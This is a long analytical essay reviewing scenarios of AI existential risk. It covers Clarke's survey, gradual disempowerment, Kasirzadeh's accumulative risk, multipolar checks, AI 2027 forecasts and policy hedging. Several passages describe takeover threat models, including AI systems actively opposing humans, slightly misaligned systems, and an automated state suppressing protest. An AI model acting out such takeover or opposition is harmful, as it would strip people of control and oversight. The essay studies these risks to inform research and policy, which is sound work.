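Four of Clarke's five mechanisms reappear here. Firms that insist on human oversight lose to those that don't, companies use their wealth to shape policy, growth hides the loss of influence, and people stop investing in skills that AI will soon have. The argument does not depend on the fifth, active opposition by the AI systems, which Shah had considered one of the two most important. It therefore assumes less about AI, but requires the stronger assumption that people will keep giving up influence even when no AI forces them to.

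*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, disputes that second assumption. It argues that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. When wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earn. The leaders of a few states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they are few enough to make a deal. The writer guessed that all humans losing power despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. The writer also saw less reason to work on a gradual problem now, since people would have time to respond as it emerged. But the writer then tried to build the best case for the other side, assuming about 20 leading companies and slightly misaligned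 AI systems that don't seek power, and found it more convincing than expected.

One of the paper's authors answered in the comments that people who are nominally in charge often have little real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the money is used. Property rights and taxes also depend on the state, which is one of the institutions in question. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The disagreement is about whether the few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and companies truly control them or mostly serve them. If they are in control, they have both the motive and the means to stop the drift. Otherwise, truthful advice may not be enough.

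*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual path to existential catastrophe that involves no takeover. Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, where an abrupt event ends or cripples humanity, with accumulative risk, where smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, governments can't restore order because people don't trust them, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

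One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replied that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence about whether a collapse would be permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticised both accounts for leaving out political conflict. He argued that they include only feedback that makes things worse, while in reality people organise, resist and sometimes reverse a trend. This criticism is slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might fail to coordinate and how an automated state could suppress protest, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But both accounts treat organised opposition as unlikely to succeed, and both depend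 on its failure. Jedlička did not assume that opposition would make the transition safe, since he thought the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social upheaval.

### Could many systems keep each other in check?

Having many powerful systems might also protect people. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. They estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

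The philosopher Leonard Dung objected in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that this partly neglects multipolar futures. If many superhuman systems existed, some or all of them misaligned and none under human control, humanity might still survive because the others would obstruct any system that tried to take over. Similarly, no individual human has ended civilisation, and large groups that might want to are hard to organise. Cappelen and colleagues count such futures under the fourth heading, although people in them do not detect or disable any AI systems. Anyone who forgets these futures when estimating the fourth probability will overestimate the risk.

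Dung's argument works best against stories in which one system tries to seize control. It is weaker against "Production Web", where no system has to defeat the others and people die from the combined effects of ordinary production. Definitions also differ, so some milder versions of part 1 could count as survival in one scheme and takeover in another. Cappelen and colleagues don't count political rule by AI systems as an existential catastrophe if people remain free in their personal lives, but Clarke and Martin would call it a takeover if the systems had undesirable goals.

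### How people respond to warnings

The slow takeover and accumulative scenarios both depend on people failing to respond to warnings, though perhaps for different reasons. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that an accident is less likely to lead to a ban on AI when risk accumulates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks held less and less cash, but they could borrow from each other when they ran short, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules. Such a system seems to cope well until it is close to collapse. In Critch's "Production Web", by contrast, the warnings are plain to see and people carry on anyway.

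If one leading company paused training after an accident, that would refute the claim that competitive pressure always prevents such pauses. But we couldn't infer from a single pause how often companies would stop, or whether they would stop for long. A pause can also fit the slow stories, because in "Another (outer) alignment failure story" people respond to accidents with repairs that work until the systems become too capable. A harder test would be a warning sign in a system that thousands of businesses already rely on, because a company that paused it would lose customers and revenue as well as research time.

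## What Clarke concluded for research and policy

Researchers who don't know which scenario to expect can study the scenarios further, choose measures that help in most of them, or spread their effort over several agendas. Clarke leaned towards all three, with varying firmness. He, Carlier and Schuett explicitly called for more research on scenarios. He stated his preference for broadly useful policy measures in one sentence of a longer overview. He only hinted at spreading effort across agendas, and he objected when a reader used the survey to compare research fields.

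### The call for more scenario research

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that there was "a lot of value" in working out how likely the scenarios are. They wanted researchers to develop the neglected ones in more detail, since respondents had rated them about as likely as the much-studied "Superintelligence". They also wanted people to look for new scenarios. Almost all the alternatives to "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and most of the ones respondents described under "other scenarios" had no public write-up.

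The three conceded that this work might be hard, because considerable disagreement remained after earlier attempts to clarify the scenarios. But they argued that few people had tried, so there were still easy gains to make. That argument was reasonable in 2021, but it gets weaker with every year of work that fails to narrow the disagreement. Nobody has repeated the survey, so it is hard to know whether later work has narrowed it.

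One reader who was already looking for new scenarios commented on the survey post that there were too many possibilities to handle easily. The reader broke scenarios down into features, such as the speed of AI progress or the technical approach behind it, and gave each feature three or four possible values. This produced tens of millions of combinations. (Twelve features with four values each already give about 16.8 million.) To shorten the list, the reader planned to ask people how likely and how serious each value was, but the survey's respondents had disagreed on much the same kind of judgements.

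In January 2022 Clarke still thought it valuable to clarify the sources of risk, because they affect which goals AI governance should pursue. However, he thought researchers, especially junior ones, often did better to pick narrow questions, which tend to be more tractable. For example, they could ask how much existential risk comes from AI agents that seek influence, rather than how much advanced AI poses in general.

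### For and against concrete stories

A concrete story makes hidden assumptions visible. "Competition leads to disaster" is hard to dispute, but if regulators in a story watch an AI-run economy damage the water supply and do nothing, readers may ask why. Details also help people discuss the same event, which the survey's short descriptions could not ensure.

In his 2023 notes on building up the field of AI governance, Clarke suggested workshops in which people tell concrete stories of how things could go badly, then work backwards to what they should do to prevent it. If the story depends on companies capturing their regulators, for instance, the group might look for ways to protect regulators from lobbying. The workshops were one item in what he called a "laundry list", and he offered no evidence that they lead to better plans.

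Christiano, who had written some of the best-known stories, was less sure of their use. In 2021 someone asked him why so few people had written concrete threat models. One of his guesses was that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening in full. He added that it was not clear what to do with such a story, and that most researchers had a more specific plan they were keener on. Writing one also takes a long time, and it is demoralising when a reader with the right background can see at once that it is wrong.

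These were guesses about why the work was rare, not arguments against doing it, and Christiano called the stories a bit of a public good. But he distinguished writing a full story from studying particular questions about the future, such as how well people will understand AI systems or how explicitly those systems will represent their preferences. An answer to one of these questions is relevant to many stories, and stays useful if a detail of any one story turns out to be wrong. Clarke similarly advised picking narrow questions. Stories are still useful for finding out which questions matter, even if the stories are unlikely.

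### What later scenario work produced

Martin, Clarke's co-author on the takeover posts, responded most directly to the survey's call. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's review for the Center on Long-Term Risk, examined catastrophes that result from human decisions rather than AI takeover. Martin could read everything that respondents had written under "other scenarios". They had described failures in automated infrastructure, the slow erosion of values and institutions, and an overly stable world stuck in a very poor state.

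Martin sorted these and other scenarios into four groups and wrote short stories for many of them. Martin judged war the biggest threat because it has clear routes to destruction on a huge scale. Stable totalitarianism seemed less plausible. "Decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without any single disaster, seemed very plausible but less likely to end in existential catastrophe. Martin put question marks in place of ratings for the last group, futures that look acceptable but fall far short of what was possible.

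The review turned a vague "other" category into scenarios that people can discuss, as Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked. It did much less to establish how likely those scenarios are. Martin scored their likelihood and severity from 1 to 10 and said the scores rested on initial intuition, so a reader who disagreed would find little reason to change their mind.

Other researchers tried to make scenarios useful without first settling how likely each one was. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, argued that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions about AI, and therefore recommended scenario planning, a group of methods for evaluating strategies under uncertainty. In *AI Clarity*, Katzke's organisation, Convergence Analysis, set out a programme to explore possible futures and the parameters that distinguish them, then look for strategies and test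 them against those futures. These tests can be useful even if nobody knows which futures are more likely, because a strategy that fails in half of the plausible ones is a poor choice either way.

Convergence Analysis also started a study group that grew to more than 30 researchers from various organisations. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, took part while drafting its own scenarios. So the work Clarke had wanted attracted people, but this doesn't show that they made better decisions as a result.

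"AI 2027" is a better test of Christiano's doubts because it is very concrete. Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company month by month as its systems take over AI research during 2027. They later came to expect slower progress than in the story, but in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported moving partway back toward faster progress. Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their forecasts hardly changed in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

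A much larger revision followed on 10 November 2026. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of "AI 2027". Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given this a probability below 4%. They all now expect AI systems that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

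On this measure, the story came closer than the mathematical model its authors built later. The comparison was possible only because the story was concrete enough to be five months early or late. But this is one comparison, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, so the lead over the story could be much smaller or larger. It also concerns the pace of AI progress, and being right about the pace tells us little about how a catastrophe would happen.

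Christiano's other doubt, that nobody knows what to do with such a story, looks weaker now. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had followed "AI 2027" with a second scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", and a proposal for regulation in the United States. Lifland and colleagues called in November for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. They reasoned that companies are not on track to align AI systems that can replace their researchers, and that using misaligned systems to build better AI would be extremely dangerous. Anyone who rejects the proposal can therefore point to the step in the story they find implausible.

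### General and specific policy measures

In his January 2022 overview of AI governance, Clarke said that policy work should mostly favour general ideas, because it is uncertain how AI will develop. He meant ideas that create the capacity to deal with a broad class of problems. He thought policy work should also push for specific ideas that are obviously good.

Clarke's example of a specific idea was a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications. He considered most of his other examples more general, including government monitoring of AI development, rules that account for advanced systems as well as current ones, and norms for publishing AI research responsibly. A government that monitors AI development could notice a dangerous jump in capabilities or a system that helps people design weapons.

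Clarke also saw value in early policy work because the people who do it gain expertise, contacts and credibility before the critical period begins, even if their ideas turn out not to be very good. But he warned that some policies could do harm, for example by limiting what governments can do later.

The same overview shows why general measures may achieve less than measures aimed at a particular scenario. If most of the risk comes from misaligned AI agents, Clarke wrote, governance should focus on whoever will build them first. If progress comes in a sudden jump, only a few actors are likely to matter, and most of the value lies in influencing them. If transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, is close, it makes less sense to build up a large field of experts slowly. Someone who knew that a jump was coming would do little to build general regulatory capacity and would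 focus on the leading developers. General measures are attractive because nobody knows whether a jump is coming, so successful scenario research would weaken the case for them.

Clarke had already distinguished two kinds of argument in his October 2021 post *General vs specific arguments for the longtermist importance of shaping AI development*, which is addressed to people who care about AI because of its effects on the very long-term future. A specific argument relies on a particular threat model, for example that something like "What failure looks like" is plausible and would destroy most of the future's value. A general argument relies only on the claims that transformative AI may arrive this century and that, if it does, shaping it is probably one of the best ways to improve the long-term future. Disagreement about scenarios therefore weakens the specific arguments but not the general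 one. Clarke thought the strongest case was a fairly general one, and regretted that introductory material usually presented something more specific.

One commenter agreed that the general argument was more likely to be correct but objected that it does little to help people decide what to do. The commenter compared it to knowing that human activity has upset the climate without knowing that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. People need the second fact to see that they could cut emissions or remove the gases from the air. The commenter also imagined an AI safety researcher who persuades a newcomer that AI will be hugely important. The newcomer starts to worry about discrimination and military AI, but the researcher assigns them to a technical problem in training AI systems on human feedback, and the general argument gives no reason to choose that problem.

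Clarke accepted that people convinced by a specific argument should work on the problem it describes. He still thought a general argument could bring people into the field, provided they then thought carefully about what would go wrong. He also agreed with another commenter that the lack of consensus on specific arguments delays many projects, because nobody knows which area is most urgent.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, described a similar mix in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. His team supported the few goals it considered clearly worth pursuing, such as certain alignment research, along with broad measures such as scholarships, career advice and professional networks. The team had struggled to find high-return grants since about 2015.

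The case for resilience is a newer form of the argument for general measures. In *Resilience for a Digital Age*, the legal scholars Citron and Eichensehr (2025) define a resilience agenda as preparing for, adapting to, withstanding and recovering from disruptions. They consider it "threat agnostic", or at least fairly neutral between threats, and point out that it relies on actions within a country's own control. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is better off whether a criminal, a foreign army or a faulty AI system caused the failure.

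Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They want a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment is only one part, and they argue that resilience, the most neglected part, must become central. Clarke preferred general measures because he did not know how AI would develop. Kapoor and colleagues argue from a definite forecast, in which capable models remain widely available and the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast AI transforms society.

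That view matters because resilience is more useful in some scenarios than in others. Backup systems help against the cascading infrastructure failures that Martin described, but they would do little against a system that can overpower every government, or against a gradual loss of influence in which nothing breaks down. Kapoor and colleagues published their argument on the same day as the AI Futures Project's call for a pause, and they criticise people who rely mainly on slowing AI down to keep society safe. Part of this dispute is about which scenarios to expect, as Clarke's account would suggest.

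Resilience may also be hard to achieve. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* favours it over restrictions on what AI companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

### The exchange with Maxime Riché

In the 2021 post on general arguments, Clarke wrote that if the strongest arguments for working on AI are very general, this suggests "a broader portfolio of work". He thought they were, so he seems to have favoured some hedging, with effort spread over several research agendas because it is unclear which risk matters most. He did not say how broad the portfolio should be or what it should contain.

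In a March 2023 comment on the survey, Maxime Riché used its probabilities to compare the importance of work on AI alignment, a partial or "naive" form of alignment, and cooperation. Riché matched each scenario with a field that would make it less likely. Taken at face value, the results implied that work on partial alignment was as important as work on hard alignment problems, and work on cooperation only half as important. The figures stayed similar when Riché allowed some scenarios to happen before others.

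Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions. Respondents were very uncertain, and the scenarios overlapped. Fields also did not match scenarios one-to-one, since he expected certain kinds of cooperation to make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He thought it made little sense to compare fields as abstract as "improving cooperation" and "hard AI alignment", and expected comparisons of specific plans to be much more useful.

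Riché was not convinced, and replied that uncertainty is a reason to diversify and seek better estimates, but not to discard the survey unless more reliable information exists elsewhere. The overlap between the three takeover scenarios and the war and misuse scenarios did not seem very large to Riché. Riché accepted that the matching needed a more precise model and that comparing specific plans is better, but pointed out that comparing fields takes far less effort. Riché then asked whether the survey showed that technical alignment, governance, cooperation and limiting misuse were all within a factor of ten of each other in importance. Clarke did not answer this in the thread.

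Clarke's objection about matching is the strongest of his reasons, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that misaligned AI and war each have a conditional probability of 15%. Alignment research removes a tenth of the first, and better cooperation removes a twentieth of both:

- Alignment: 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 percentage points.
- Cooperation: (0.05 × 15) + (0.05 × 15) = 1.5 percentage points.

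The two fields are equally valuable here. Under a one-to-one match, however, cooperation gets credit only for its effect on war (0.75 points), so it looks half as valuable as alignment. Riché also estimated that cooperation was half as important as hard alignment, so correcting an error of this size would close the gap.

The example also suggests why Riché's method tends to make fields look similar. The medians for the named scenarios were nearly equal, so fields matched with one scenario each get similar scores unless the fields would remove very different shares of the risk. The survey does not measure those shares. One of its authors told another reader that they had deliberately asked about scenarios, not interventions.

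### What hedging needs besides probabilities

Riché was right that uncertain estimates can still be useful, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify hedging. Investors spread their money to avoid ruin if one company fails. Someone who only wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible should put each additional researcher wherever they expect that person to reduce the risk most, even if everyone ends up in one field.

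When hedging is worthwhile, it is usually because of diminishing returns. Suppose the probabilities of the scenarios are fixed, and 100 researchers would remove 1.5 points of risk working on alignment but only 1 point working on cooperation. If a second group of 100 in alignment would achieve as much as the first, it is best to put all 200 there, because that removes 3 points and an even split removes only 2.5. But if the second group would add only 0.5 points, because the first has already solved the easier problems, an even split is better, since putting all 200 in alignment would remove only 2 points.

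Neglectedness, or how few people already work on a problem, matters because the next researcher in a neglected field is more likely to find easy problems that nobody has solved. Keeping experts in several fields also has some value. If new evidence makes one scenario look more likely, it is easier to expand a small field that studies it than to start one from nothing.

Tractability, or how much progress additional effort would bring, is a separate matter. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% for 18 of 24 risks if nothing changes. When they assumed pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. So experts think feasible measures can lower many of these risks. But the count doesn't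 show where effort achieves most, because a risk that falls from 40% to 15% is still among the five, even though it fell much further than one that drops off the list by going from 11% to 9%.

Comparing specific plans, as Clarke proposes, would take these factors into account together, because a plan has a cost and people can estimate its effect on each scenario. Several plans in his 2022 overview would affect more than one scenario. The Windfall Clause, for example, is a proposal to share the profits of advanced AI, which would make companies less eager to race each other and also reduce inequality. Other plans would help in one scenario and do harm in another. Martin noted that surveillance might be necessary to stop terrorists from using dangerous AI, but that it could gradually expand until it supported a totalitarian state. A comparison that considered surveillance only in the misuse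 scenario would miss that harm.
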